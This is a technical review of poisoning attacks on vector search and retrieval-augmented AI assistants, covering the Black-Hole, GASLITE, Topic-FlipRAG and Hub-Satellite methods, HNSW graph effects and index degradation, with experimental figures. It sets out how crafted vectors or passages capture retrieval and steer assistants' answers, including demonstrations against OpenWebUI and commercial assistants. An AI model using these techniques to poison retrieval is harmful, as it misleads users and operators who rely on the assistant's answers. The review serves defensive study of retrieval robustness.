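In the main experiment, the attacker can export the whole database and insert crafted vectors equal to 1% of its size, spread over more than 3,000 clusters. Li and colleagues measured the effect on 3,000 queries per collection. Besides HotpotQA, they used Natural Questions (NQ), which pairs questions with Wikipedia passages, and MSMARCO, which pairs real search queries with web passages. The table gives malicious occupancy (MO@10) under exact search, followed by the retrieval success rate.

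| Model | HotpotQA | NQ | MSMARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 77.0% / 93.4% | 52.9% / 72.6% | 54.9% / 72.1% |
| BGE | 72.7% / 94.4% | 57.9% / 80.3% | 29.6% / 46.2% |
| GTE | 68.1% / 90.4% | 47.2% / 69.9% | 30.5% / 48.1% |

Including three ANN indexes, occupancy ranged from 65% to 81% on HotpotQA, 46% to 59% on NQ and 30% to 58% on MSMARCO.

When crafted vectors reached a result list, they took between six and eight of its ten places on average (occupancy divided by success rate). The vectors around one centroid are all about equally far from a query, so a query that retrieves one usually retrieves many. This makes the attack more damaging than a single hub for a system that reads the whole list. In a question-answering pipeline, the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that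 require several facts.

An insertion rate of 1% amounts to tens of thousands of entries in these collections. The next table shows occupancy for Contriever at different rates, with the approximate number of inserted vectors in brackets.

| Insertion rate | HotpotQA | NQ | MSMARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 41.3% (5,200) | 17.2% (2,700) | 15.2% (8,800) |
| 0.5% | 69.0% (26,000) | 41.8% (13,000) | 40.7% (44,000) |
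| 1.0% | 77.0% (52,000) | 52.9% (27,000) | 54.9% (88,000) |
| 1.5% | 77.5% (78,000) | 53.3% (40,000) | 55.2% (133,000) |

The paper's text gives a different range for HotpotQA, from 19.30% to 93.66%, but the tabulated results at a 1% insertion rate match the main experiment. Occupancy barely rises at higher rates. It is much lower at 0.1%, though each inserted vector takes more places on average. Someone adding documents one at a time would struggle to insert 50,000 unnoticed. Inserting that many is more plausible through a bulk import or a downloaded dataset.

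### How much of the database the attacker must see

A partial export still gives the attacker useful centroids. With 10% of the stored vectors, occupancy was 61.9% on HotpotQA, 26.4% on NQ and 19.3% on MSMARCO. Compared with a full export, the attack kept more than half its effect on HotpotQA, barely more than half on NQ and only about a third on MSMARCO. Li and colleagues' claim that a 10% export preserves more than half the effect is therefore not true of MSMARCO.

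An attacker who cannot export anything can use clusters of public queries, which sometimes work better than a full export. With Contriever, using public queries instead of a full export raised occupancy from 77.0% to 93.4% on HotpotQA and from 52.9% to 81.5% on NQ, but lowered it from 54.9% to 39.0% on MSMARCO. Li and colleagues attribute the gains to the form of the queries. Questions resemble one another even when their subjects differ, so their embeddings lie in similar regions, away from the documents. A centroid of public questions can therefore be closer to a new question than a centroid of documents.

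This version exceeded 30% occupancy on 10 of 14 collections and reached 98.3% on Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate. It did poorly on SCIDOCS, Quora, TREC-COVID and ArguAna, where queries and documents have similar embeddings. In Quora this is because the task is to match questions with other questions, and in ArguAna because the queries are whole arguments, longer on average than the documents. Such queries already have legitimate entries close to them, which leaves less room for a crafted vector. The attack therefore threatens a system that answers short questions from long documents more than one that finds similar items.

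In the three pre-embedded public datasets that Li and colleagues altered, crafted vectors took 71% to 76% of the top-ten places and reached at least 93% of queries. The datasets held encyclopedia entries, emoji descriptions and Czech Wikipedia articles. The attacker knows every vector in the collection, so the results resemble those of a full export. Importing the altered copy into a larger database would dilute the effect, but these figures do not measure by how much.

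Li and colleagues measured what happens when a database changes after the attack. Adding vectors from other collections, up to half the size of the original, reduced occupancy from about 77% to 33% on HotpotQA but by only one percentage point on MSMARCO. Deleting legitimate vectors helped the attack slightly because it removed competitors.

A collection's size alone offers little protection. On a version of MSMARCO with 138 million documents, occupancy was 64.0% with a full export and 81.5% with public queries. For the public queries, Li and colleagues used four million web queries that did not overlap with the test queries. The calculation is practical at this scale, since clustering 100 million vectors took less than three hours on one graphics processor. The number of insertions would be a serious obstacle, because a collection of this size would need 1.4 million crafted vectors at the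 1% rate of the main experiment.

### When the attacker can only write text

An attacker who can insert only text must find words that the model will embed near the chosen point. That search takes much more computation than writing a vector directly, so experiments with text insert tens or hundreds of passages instead of tens of thousands.

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, showed that such a search could produce hubs. They grouped sample queries into clusters and made one passage of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) for each cluster. Their method started from an ordinary passage and replaced tokens one at a time, using the model's gradients to estimate how each replacement would change the passage's similarity to the queries. It needs the model's weights and a set of sample queries.

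The results varied widely between models. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) repeated the experiment with the original code. The table shows the share of NQ test queries with a crafted passage in the top 20, in the original study and then in the reproduction.

| Model | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
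| Contriever | 84.2% / 80.1% | 98.1% / 97.2% | 99.4% / 99.2% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MSMARCO | 0.5% / 48.4% | 52.5% / 84.0% | 80.9% / 96.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% / 1.0% | 14.7% / 14.3% | 34.3% / 34.5% |
| DPR, trained on NQ | 0.0% / 0.0% | 3.8% / 1.3% | 18.8% / 7.0% |

With 500 crafted passages, Zhong and colleagues got at least one retrieved for at least half the NQ queries on every model in their main comparison. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas reproduced most of the findings. The large exception is the fine-tuned Contriever, for which they suspect a typing error in the original paper.

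Passages optimised for one set of queries often worked on others. Fifty passages written for NQ and Contriever appeared in the results for 94.1% of the questions in a financial collection. Passages optimised for one model did not carry over to other models. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% even between the two versions of Contriever, and most transfers in the reproduction had a success rate of zero. None of the passages written for Contriever appeared in the results of BM25, a standard keyword search.

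Contriever is unusually easy to attack because it compares vectors by inner product and some texts produce very long vectors. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas measured an average length of 8.51 for their crafted passages and 1.69 for ordinary ones. On Dragon+, a more robust model, the lengths were 70.87 and 65.65. An attacker who controls only text can therefore exploit vector length on some models. They also tried targeting clusters of documents instead of queries. On both versions of Contriever, crafted passages equal to 0.01% of the collection reached more than 80% of queries, but the attack had little effect on DPR or Dragon+. The collections were small, so 0.01% was about one passage in one and six in the other.

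Early attacks were also much less successful when the passage had to convey a message. When Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a false claim about the government, the success rate on Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten.

GASLITE, Ben-Tov and Sharif's method, keeps the attacker's message intact and adds a string of optimised words after it. It replaces several words in each round and checks that the finished text converts back to the same tokens it optimised. Some earlier attacks lost strength because their tokens changed when converted to text and back. GASLITE needs the model's weights and sample queries, but no stored documents.

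Ben-Tov and Sharif tested it on the 8.8 million passages of MSMARCO, with three levels of knowledge about the queries.

| Target | Passages inserted | Queries with a crafted passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| One known query | 1 | 100% on all nine models |
| Unseen queries on a known topic | 10 | More than 50% on six of nine models |
| Unseen queries on any subject | 100 | 5% to 20% on most models |

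For a known query, the crafted passage was always the top result. Just repeating the query in a passage, which requires no access to the model, put that passage in the top ten in 31% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. To test whole topics, Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight subjects, such as Harry Potter, and used half of the queries about each to write the passages and the other half to test them. Repeating sample queries failed in this test, except on Contriever.

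The GASLITE paper also simulated an attacker who could place vectors exactly at the averages of the query clusters. On the topic queries, GASLITE achieved most of this ideal attack's success on every model. Being limited to text therefore weakens the attack only slightly if the model's weights are available and the topic is narrow. When queries can be on any subject, the obstacle is the number of entries the attacker needs. A single passage reached none of those queries, because no point is close enough to all of them.

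Vector length does not affect cosine similarity, but models that use this measure also differed in vulnerability. GASLITE was more effective against models that give unrelated texts a high similarity, such as E5, than against models that spread texts more evenly, such as MiniLM. This is a correlation across a few models, but it agrees with the geometry, since a vector at the centre of a group is more similar to the group's members when they point in similar directions. On topic queries, Qwen3-Embedding, a newer design built from a large language model, was about as vulnerable as the average of the original nine models.

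All these methods search for text by replacing one word at a time. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and Kanoulas, 2025) instead alters the embeddings of all a document's words together, then translates the result back into text. The new text is meaningless, but its overall embedding stays close to the original document's. Writing one passage took about two minutes, roughly a quarter of the time word replacement took. The attacker needs the model's weights and some of the stored documents, but no queries.

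In one test, Li, Lupart and colleagues made a nonsense counterpart of the top result for each query. The counterpart reached the top ten for 32% to 50% of queries across six collections. In another, they clustered the documents and imitated the document nearest each centroid. They report high success on Touché-2020, a collection of arguments, with about 38 crafted passages, equal to only 0.01% of the collection. However, they count an attack as successful if a crafted passage outranks the lowest-ranked relevant document. Queries in that collection have 19 relevant documents on average, so a crafted passage can succeed while ranking far down the list. Imitating an existing document also gives up the advantage of the empty centre, which was so important in the experiments with images.

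### Applications and deployed systems

Several researchers have tried crafted entries in working software. Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, a popular program for chatting with a language model about your own files, and added ten passages they had crafted earlier for MSMARCO's Harry Potter queries. OpenWebUI cut the text into new pieces, often joining a crafted passage to part of the story. Crafted text was still among the three retrieved pieces for 65% of 20 test questions, and 35% of the answers turned negative about Harry Potter. Without the optimised words, the same hostile message was retrieved for 5% of the questions and changed no answers.

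A second test simulated a shop search in which an attacker promotes an invented phone brand. Ben-Tov and Sharif added 200 passages promoting real phones to MSMARCO to give the attacker competition. Ten copies of a plain advertisement for the invented brand never reached the top ten, but ten optimised passages reached it for 76.2% of unseen queries about buying a phone. Before the attack, the collection's roughly 115,000 passages mentioning the iPhone or Apple reached the top ten for 77.5%.

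Zhang and colleagues attacked an image-search application published by Pinecone, a vector database company. They did not have the application's exact model, so they used a public one from the same family. Their altered image was the top result for 7.5% of queries and reached the top five for 31.7%. The application is an example for developers, and they filled it with only 200 bird photographs, so the test is weak evidence about a large commercial service.

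The demonstrations against major commercial assistants worked differently. The EchoLeak e-mail, which targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, covered many subjects under separate headings. If an index splits such a message into sections, each section can match queries on its own subject without being a hub. GeminiJack, which the security firm Noma demonstrated against Google's Gemini Enterprise in 2025, relied on a planted document that was relevant to an employee's search. Both demonstrations show that outsiders can get text into a company's index and that an assistant will retrieve it, but they are not evidence that a vector near the centre can capture unrelated queries in a commercial product.

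There is even less evidence of criminal use. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas call corpus poisoning fairly common and give malicious product descriptions in online shops as an example, but they cite no incident. Zhang and colleagues point out that music-streaming services constantly fight attempts to promote songs by manipulation, which shows a motive for making hubs. Neither group describes anyone using a crafted vector against a live service.

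## Does the graph make crafted entries easier or harder to reach?

In an exact search, a crafted entry takes a place in the top k if fewer than k stored vectors are closer to the query. An HNSW search must also reach the entry through the graph. The same is true of legitimate entries, so the graph can hinder an attack if the search misses the crafted entry, or help it if the search misses legitimate entries that are closer to the query.

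Suppose a system returns five results, and the exact ranking for a query begins L1, C1, L2, C2, L3, C3, L4, where L marks a legitimate entry and C a crafted one. Exact search returns two crafted entries. If an HNSW search misses L2, C3 moves into the top five and the user gets three. If it misses C1 instead, C3 replaces it and the user still gets two. An attacker with spare entries just below the cut-off therefore loses little when the search misses an entry, and sometimes gains.

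### Many crafted vectors, or one known query

The Black-Hole Attack, which places vectors at cluster centres, works slightly better under HNSW than under exact search. With the Contriever model on HotpotQA, Li and colleagues measured a malicious occupancy of 76.97% under exact search and 80.86% under HNSW. The table shows the rise in occupancy, in percentage points, when they replaced exact search with HNSW or with an inverted-file (IVF) index, which has no graph.

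| Model | HotpotQA (HNSW / IVF) | NQ (HNSW / IVF) | MSMARCO (HNSW / IVF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +3.9 / +3.0 | +2.4 / +1.5 | +3.5 / +2.1 |
| BGE | +5.0 / +1.1 | +1.5 / +1.1 | +1.4 / +1.2 |
| GTE | +4.0 / +1.9 | +0.9 / +2.0 | +0.7 / +1.4 |

Each measurement used 3,000 queries, so chance could explain a difference of about one point, but all 18 changes are increases. The increases must come from the approximate search missing legitimate vectors, because both indexes rank the vectors they examine by true distance. They also occur in IVF, which has no graph. A version of IVF that also compresses the vectors, and so ranks them by estimated distance, changed occupancy by between −5.1 and +0.5 points.

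The crafted vectors could easily fill the gaps because there were often more of them ranked just below tenth place. On HotpotQA, each centre had an average of up to 17 almost identical crafted vectors around it. The success rates fit this explanation. With Contriever on HotpotQA, the share of queries with at least one crafted result rose only from 93.4% to 94.1%, so most of the additional crafted results were in lists that already contained some.

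The walk may also reach central vectors unusually easily. *Down with the Hierarchy* reports that, in graphs of legitimate data, the most visited 1% of nodes tended to link to one another, and searches passed through such nodes mainly in the first 5–10% of their steps. A crafted vector near the centre might join this group. However, the pattern was much weaker under cosine similarity, the measure Li and colleagues used.

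Changing the index settings made little difference to the Black-Hole Attack. Li and colleagues varied M from 4 to 64, ef_search from 16 to 256 and ef_construction from 40 to 800, again with Contriever on HotpotQA. Occupancy stayed within about 10% of the exact-search figure throughout.

The graph matters even less when the attacker knows the query. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) placed ten vectors close together around a target query in a collection of 100,000 documents. The crafted vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the query, while a document needed only about 0.68 to reach the top ten. On average, the crafted vectors took 9.96 of the ten places under exact search and 9.9 on a live HNSW index, where they took at least half the places for every target. Ten documents of ordinary text, each combining the query's terms with a false claim, also took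 all ten places on HNSW.

This loss is smaller than the loss for ordinary entries. Pathak and Sharma's *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) reports a recall of about 0.93 to 0.96 for HNSW on a collection of the same size with the same embedding model. If the walk had missed crafted vectors at that rate, they would have held between 9.3 and 9.6 places.

The way HNSW inserts vectors probably explains the difference. If a new vector almost coincides with a future query, the search for the vector's neighbours follows nearly the same path as the query will, and the index links the vector to nodes at the end of that path. The query's search is then likely to reach a node linked to the crafted vector. Once the search finds one member of the group, the links between members lead it to the others.

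### A few documents spread over a topic

When an attacker inserts only a few documents to cover a whole topic, they are too few to surround every possible query, and each is only slightly closer to a typical query than the legitimate documents around it. HNSW was a substantial obstacle to one attack of this kind.

*Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) describes an attack that tries to change the opinion a RAG system expresses across many related queries. Chen and colleagues adapted it to promote a chosen product or practice. They rewrote 40 or 60 existing passages to include the promotional claim and rank higher for sample queries, then tried to retrieve them with exact search and with HNSW. For the sample queries, the retrieval success rate was 8.6 percentage points lower under HNSW than under exact search in a collection of 500,000 documents, and 17.4 points lower in a collection of one million. Results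 for unseen queries followed the same trend.

These losses are larger than the usual errors of an HNSW index would explain. With a recall of 0.93, as in Pathak and Sharma's index, an attack would lose at most about 7 points if the walk missed crafted documents as often as ordinary ones. Either recall was lower in these larger collections, or the rewritten passages were harder to reach than most entries. The second explanation is plausible because the method starts from passages near the bottom of the 1,000 most relevant to the topic, and these passages may lie at the topic's edge.

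Competition from legitimate documents reduced the attacks' success more than the graph did. With 40 crafted passages, Topic-FlipRAG's success rate on unseen queries fell from 93.7% among 10,000 documents to 9.2% among 500,000. The rate for PoisonedRAG, which writes documents for particular questions, fell from 90.8% to 9.6% between 10,000 and 100,000 documents, although it still reached all the queries it was written for. All these figures come from HNSW and so include the graph's effect, but the graph lowered success by only 8.6 points at 500,000 documents, far less than the overall fall of more than 80 points.

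The exact success rates of the two older attacks are uncertain. At 500,000 documents, Chen and colleagues report 9.2% for Topic-FlipRAG in tests with one answering model and 17.0% with another. The choice of answering model should not by itself change the rate, because retrieval finishes before the model sees anything. The crafted passages may have differed between the two tests.

### The Hub-Satellite attack

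Chen and colleagues designed their own attack, which aims to cover a topic with documents that are easier for the graph walk to find. Most of the documents are Satellites, each written to match the questions in one region of the topic, such as a treatment's side effects or its cost. A few are Hubs, which share content with all the regions. Despite their name, Hubs are not retrieved very often, and detectors that look for very frequently retrieved entries missed them.

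The attacker cannot create links directly, but HNSW links vectors that lie close together, so documents that share content are likely to become neighbours in the graph. A walk that reaches one Satellite can then continue to a Hub and from there to Satellites in other regions.

The test covered eight topics, including diabetes treatment, debt management and pest control, with 5,000 unseen queries on each. The smaller set of crafted documents had 2 Hubs and 38 Satellites, and the larger had 4 Hubs and 56 Satellites. For collections built from Wikipedia, the table shows the share of queries with at least one crafted document in the top five results.

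| Documents in the collection | 40 crafted documents | 60 crafted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 88.7% | 89.6% |
| 1 million | 78.1% | 79.4% |
| 2 million | 72.5% | 74.0% |

At two million documents, Topic-FlipRAG and PoisonedRAG reached at most 6% of test queries written by a language model. The Hub-Satellite attack reached 59% to 61% of questions from real users at the same size. It also reached 60% to 69% when the target used a different embedding model from the one the attacker had practised on. Results varied widely across specialised collections of two million documents, with about 48% to 54% on medical abstracts and company filings and more than 93% on environmental health texts.

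### What the graph looked like

Chen and colleagues examined the links in the two-million-document index. All the crafted documents belonged to a single connected component, so any two of them were joined by a path through crafted documents alone. About 45% of the Satellites had a direct link to a Hub, and the rest must have been connected through other Satellites. Every document in the group promotes the same product or practice with the same claim, which already makes their embeddings similar.

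After Chen and colleagues deleted a random quarter or half of the crafted documents, the remaining ones still formed one component. In an index of two million documents, the 20 left from the set of 40 reached 60.8% of queries, about 12 points less than the full set, so finding and deleting half of such a group would leave most of the attack working.

They also traced the searches and found that, with ef_search at 16, a search that reached one crafted document went on to visit an average of 25.9 others from the set of 40, or 34.3 from the set of 60. With ef_search at 128, it visited 37.4 and 56.1 others, nearly all of each set. The search visits a document when it measures the document's distance from the query, but it could return at most five documents. The number of visits can exceed ef_search because, with M at 16, each node the search examines may have up to 32 neighbours on the bottom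 layer.

As ef_search increased, the share of queries for which the walk first found at least one Satellite through a Hub rose from 29.2% to 78.2% with 40 documents and from 41.8% to 93.8% with 60. This shows that walks often pass through Hubs, but they might have found the Satellites without them, since a longer search explores more of the group by every route.

### How much the graph contributed

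To measure the benefit of Hubs, Chen and colleagues made another set of the same size without them, writing new Satellites with no preference for closeness to a Hub. They compared both sets under exact search and under HNSW. The improvement from Hubs under exact search comes from better matching with the queries, and any further improvement under HNSW comes from the graph.

| Retrieval success at two million documents | 40 crafted documents | 60 crafted documents |
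|---|---|---|
| Satellites only, ef_search 16 | 56.30% | 59.60% |
| Hubs and Satellites, ef_search 16 | 65.90% | 68.50% |
| Improvement under HNSW, ef_search 16 | 9.60 points | 8.90 points |
| Improvement under exact search | 0.69 points | 0.35 points |
| Improvement due to the graph, ef_search 16 | 8.91 points | 8.56 points |
| Improvement due to the graph, ef_search 256 | 0.71 points | 0.96 points |

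The Hub-Satellite design therefore exploits the graph, but mainly when the search is narrow. The comparison set had no Hubs and also used new Satellites, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the Hubs from the effect of writing Satellites to lie closer together.

A narrow search hindered the attack even with the Hubs. With 60 crafted documents, success rose from 68.5% at an ef_search of 16 to 73.8% at 128 and 74.1% at 256. Based on the improvements in the table, the Satellites alone would have reached about 72.8% at 256. Narrowing the search from 256 to 16 therefore lowered success by about 13 points for the Satellites alone and by less than 6 points with the Hubs, so adding the Hubs more than halved the loss.

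Most of the attack's success came from the Satellites' match with the queries. Without Hubs, the Satellites still reached 56% to 60% of queries at an ef_search of 16, about ten times the best result of the older attacks in a collection of this size. The content of the message also mattered more than the graph. When Chen and colleagues dropped the requirement that each document tie its factual statements to the promoted product or practice, the retrieval rate with 40 documents rose from 72.5% to 88.2%. But fewer answers recommended the product or practice, so the attacker has a reason to keep the requirement despite the lower retrieval rate.

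M had less effect than ef_search. The order of insertion had almost none, although each new vector can change existing links. Chen and colleagues tried inserting the crafted documents before the legitimate ones, after them, and into a finished index. Success rates differed by at most 0.15 points. An attacker who inserts documents late therefore succeeds about as often as one who inserts them early, and rebuilding the index from the same documents does not remove the attack. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion about rebuilding for the Black-Hole Attack, but they infer it from similar results across index types.

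### Reconciling the results

The experiments used different measures of success, so the sizes of the effects in this table are not directly comparable.

| Attack | Crafted entries per 100,000 documents | Placement | Effect of the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-Hole, HotpotQA | 1,000 | Groups at cluster centres | Occupancy 4 to 5 points higher than under exact search |
| Ten vectors around one query | 10 | All beside a known query | Occupancy about 0.6 points lower than under exact search |
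| Topic-FlipRAG, 1 million documents | 4 to 6 | Spread over a topic | Success 17.4 points lower than under exact search |
| Hub-Satellite, 2 million documents | 3 | Spread over a topic, with shared content | Success 5.6 points lower at ef_search 16 than at 256 |

Collection size alone does not explain why the graph hindered some attacks and not others. The graph hindered Topic-FlipRAG twice as much at a million documents as at 500,000, but it did not hinder the Black-Hole Attack in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million. The Black-Hole Attack inserts a fixed percentage of the collection, so the number of crafted vectors grows with the number of competitors, whereas Topic-FlipRAG used the same 40 or 60 passages when the collection doubled.

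Search effort does not explain it either. For ef_search values from 16 to 256, both the Black-Hole and the Hub-Satellite results stayed within about 10%. Topic-FlipRAG's losses occurred at 128, where the Hub-Satellite attack's success had nearly levelled off.

The placement of the crafted entries fits the results better. The graph reduces an attack's success only slightly when several crafted entries lie near the query, or when one is far closer to it than any legitimate entry. The reduction is larger when a query has only one or two crafted entries within range and they barely rank in the top results, because a single missed link can then make the attack fail. This is an inference from different attacks on different collections. A direct test would compare exact search with HNSW on the same number of crafted entries, first tightly grouped and then widely spread.

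No choice of index settings protects against all these attacks. Exact search would slightly reduce the occupancy of the Black-Hole Attack, but it would help Topic-FlipRAG. A higher ef_search finds more legitimate documents and also more of the Hub-Satellite group. Operators can still use exact search to investigate a suspicious result by repeating the query. If the entry stays in the top k, it is there because of its position in the embedding space. If it drops out, the approximate search had missed at least one closer vector.

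## Can insertions make the index miss legitimate results or slow down?

An attacker might want to damage the index so that searches miss legitimate entries or take longer, whether or not they return the attacker's entries. Researchers have constructed datasets on which graph search fails badly, and ordinary updates gradually damage real HNSW indexes. However, no published work appears to show an attacker causing missed results or slower searches through the ordinary insertion interface.

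### A dataset that misleads the search

In *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations*, Indyk and Xu (2023) constructed two-dimensional datasets on which HNSW and similar indexes must examine about a tenth of the stored points to find a query's nearest neighbours. The million-point version has three dense square grids, and the query's nearest neighbour lies apart from them with four other points beside it. For HNSW, thin chains of points connect the grids so that a search can move between them.

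| Group | Points | Nearest corner | Distance to the query | Distance to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 800,000 | (−12,000, 12,000) | 14,400 | 16,300 |
| P | 100,000 | (−10,000, 0) | 6,000 | 10,050 |
| P′ | 100,000 | (0, 10,000) | 10,800 | 9,000 |
| Answer | 5 | (0, 1,000) | 4,100 | – |

The search fails in four steps:

1. M holds most of the points, so searches usually start there.
2. When the index inserts the answer, the search for its neighbours ends in P′, which is closer to the answer than P is. The answer gets links from P′ and none from P.
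3. When the query arrives, the search heads for P, which is closer to the query than P′ is.
4. Every point in P is closer to the query than any point in P′, so the search works through all of P before it tries P′. If its list is shorter than P, the list fills with points from P and the search stops without finding the answer.

Indyk and Xu tested collections of 100,000 to 2 million points. Even with a candidate list as long as a tenth of the collection, HNSW found on average 10% of the five nearest neighbours. NSG found 27%, and the standard version of DiskANN, a graph index from Microsoft, found none. With an ordinary ef_search of a few hundred, a search of such a collection would finish quickly but return the wrong points.

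This is a worst case for one chosen query, and Indyk and Xu placed every point themselves. They leave open whether carefully chosen queries could cause similar failures on real data.

### What theory can guarantee

Indyk and Xu also proved a guarantee for a slower way of building DiskANN, which considers every stored point as a possible neighbour instead of only those that a search finds. The proof relies on DiskANN's pruning rule, which drops a candidate only if it is closer to a neighbour already kept than to the point being linked, by more than a factor α, typically 2. HNSW's rule corresponds to an α of 1, which prunes too many candidates for the proof to hold.

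From any node in the resulting graph, there is either a direct link to a given target or a link to a node at most 1/α times as far from it. Suppose the true nearest neighbour is at distance D from the query and the search has reached a node at distance d. The next node is then at a distance of at most

(d + D)/α + D.

With α = 2, D = 1 and a starting distance of 100, this bound falls to 51.5, then 27.3, then 15.1, and approaches 3. In general, the search gets within about (α + 1)/(α − 1) times the true nearest distance. On the constructed dataset, however, it found the exact answer in at most two steps.

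The guarantee is weak for text embeddings. If all vectors have length 1 and the best match has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the query, any vector with a cosine above −0.8 is less than three times as far from the query as the best match. That would include almost the whole collection. The bound on the time per step also grows exponentially with intrinsic dimension. Building the index is impractical because it takes several hundred hours for collections of more than 100,000 points.

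No choice of links can make graph search fast on every dataset. Daliri, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues proved this in *On Worst-Case Guarantees for Graph-Based Vector Search* (2026), using n vectors at right angles to one another, whose lengths increase from a₁ to aₙ. The squared distance between vectors i and j is aᵢ² + aⱼ², so the shortest vector is the nearest neighbour of all the others, the next shortest is their second nearest, and so on. A search for any stored vector examines nodes in the same order until it reaches its target, which takes a number of comparisons proportional to n. The proof extends to cosine similarity and HNSW.

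The dataset is an extreme case of hubness, but it requires as many dimensions as vectors, so no collection of a million text embeddings could have this structure. For data with far fewer dimensions, Daliri and colleagues have a weaker result that applies only to purely greedy search, which HNSW does not use on its bottom layer.

They also got around the limit by adding points that searches can pass through but never return. In their experiments, these points were cluster centroids, numbering 5% to 25% of the collection, and adding them improved the trade-off between speed and recall on several standard datasets. The Black-Hole Attack also inserts vectors at cluster centroids, but it causes harm because searches return them as results.

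### Entries that become unreachable

HNSW drops surplus links in one direction only, so a node can lose all its incoming links. Searches then cannot reach it, even with a higher ef_search, unless it is the entry point.

*Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) reports that nodes seldom become unreachable while an index is being built, but that this becomes common with repeated deletions and insertions. The paper traces the problem to how hnswlib reuses the space of deleted entries. When a new vector replaces a deleted one, the library pools the deleted node's neighbours and their neighbours, then chooses new links for each of the deleted node's neighbours from this pool. A neighbour may drop an existing link in the process, and if that was the only link to another node, that node becomes unreachable. A node can also become unreachable if its only incoming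 link came from the deleted entry.

To measure the effect, Xiao and colleagues deleted a random 5% of the SIFT image collection and reinserted it, 3,000 times. By the end, 3% to 4% of the entries were unreachable and recall had fallen by about 3%. If unreachable entries are as likely as any others to be among a query's true neighbours, recall should fall by about their share of the collection, which is consistent with these figures. The test was severe, since it replaced the equivalent of the whole collection 150 times.

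Lighter use does much less damage. In *Robust HNSW Vector Retrieval under Dynamic Product Updates via Local Rewiring*, Sengupta (2026) updated 10,000 entries in an index of 100,000 Amazon products. The standard repair made 26 more products unreachable, 21 of them electronics. This hardly affects overall search quality, but it matters to the sellers of those products.

Such a small loss barely changes average recall. In a test of 1,000 queries with ten results each, losing 26 of 100,000 products would remove only two or three results. Of the three repair methods Sengupta compared, the standard one had the smallest fall in recall but left the most unreachable nodes. Recall fell by 1% to 3% across the tests, but Sengupta computed the exact answers before the updates, so part of the fall may reflect changes in the data.

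The proposed repairs change fewer links or search for the lost entries separately:

- Xiao and colleagues choose new links from a smaller pool, which slows the growth of unreachable points. They also keep a second index of entries that the main one can no longer find, search both, and merge the results. They rebuild the second index after every 40,000 replacements.
- Sengupta picks one neighbour of the removed node at random and links the others to it. On a million SIFT vectors, the standard repair left about three times as many unreachable nodes as this method and took roughly ten times as long per update. On the Amazon products, the new method stopped the growth entirely.
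- Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Topology-Aware Localized Update Strategy for Graph-Based ANN Index*, work on indexes stored on disk. They replace a link to a deleted node with links to a few of that node's most similar neighbours, usually just one.

Many disk-based systems save time by applying updates in large batches, but this can lower recall. When Yu and colleagues raised the batch size in one such system, FreshDiskANN, from 0.1% to 8% of an image collection, updates ran almost nine times as fast and recall fell by 8.39%.

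None of these experiments involved an attacker. The deletions were random or imitated normal catalogue changes.

### Duplicates that slow the index

Large numbers of duplicate vectors have slowed real systems. After building a graph, Lucene used to run a step that joined any disconnected parts. The bug report *HNSW connect components can take an inordinate amount of time* (benwtrent, 2025) describes users for whom this step occupied a processor for hours, perhaps days, because their data contained many duplicates or tightly clustered vectors.

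In a test that used only 16 distinct vectors, each repeated many times, HNSW's rule for choosing neighbours left the graph so sparse that its 39,139 entries formed 36,597 separate parts on the bottom layer. Joining each part took about 9,000 distance computations on average, or roughly 330 million in total. Apache Lucene disabled this joining step in version 9.12.2, which removes the delay but leaves the parts disconnected.

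Duplicates can also slow searches. Lucene's search used to explore candidates that tied with the lowest score it would accept. If all the vectors were identical, every candidate tied, so the search kept going. benwtrent changed the code to require a strictly better score.

MariaDB handles duplicates by preferring neighbours outside a small radius around each node. This preserves links to the rest of the graph but leaves few links among the duplicates, so finding all of them can be slow. In MariaDB's tracker, the developers propose storing each group of duplicates as a single vector with a list of the entries it represents. They note that this would not help with vectors that are very close together but not identical, which an attacker could easily produce.

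### Insertion order and intrinsic dimension

Recall also depends on the data and the order in which the index receives them. In *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall*, Elliott and Clark built indexes from clean data with settings typical of commercial products. On artificial vectors with 1,024 coordinates, recall fell by about 50% as the number of independent directions in the data approached 1,024.

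Elliott and Clark then estimated the intrinsic dimension around each vector from its 100 nearest neighbours and sorted real collections by that estimate before insertion. Changing the order shifted recall by up to 12.8 percentage points. Inserting vectors from low-dimensional neighbourhoods first gave worse results, which they attribute to tight local groups forming before the graph has links across the whole space. For product images from two online shops, changing the order in which categories were inserted shifted recall by up to 8 points.

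Insertion order barely affected the Hub-Satellite attack, but Chen and colleagues changed the position of only the crafted documents, a tiny fraction of the collection, whereas Elliott and Clark reordered whole collections. Someone who adds a few entries to a large index has little control over the overall order. Neither experiment tested a supplier of much of the initial data, who has more control.

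### Could an attacker cause this damage?

Published insertion attacks, such as the Black-Hole Attack by Li and colleagues, are designed to promote the attacker's entries. Legitimate entries drop out of the results mainly because the attacker's entries outrank them, not because the attack damages the graph.

The constructed datasets are adversarial in the mathematical sense, because someone chose them to make the search fail. But a real attacker adds entries to an existing collection and cannot move the legitimate ones. It is an open question whether a modest number of additions could hide a particular document from the search, as P hides the answer.

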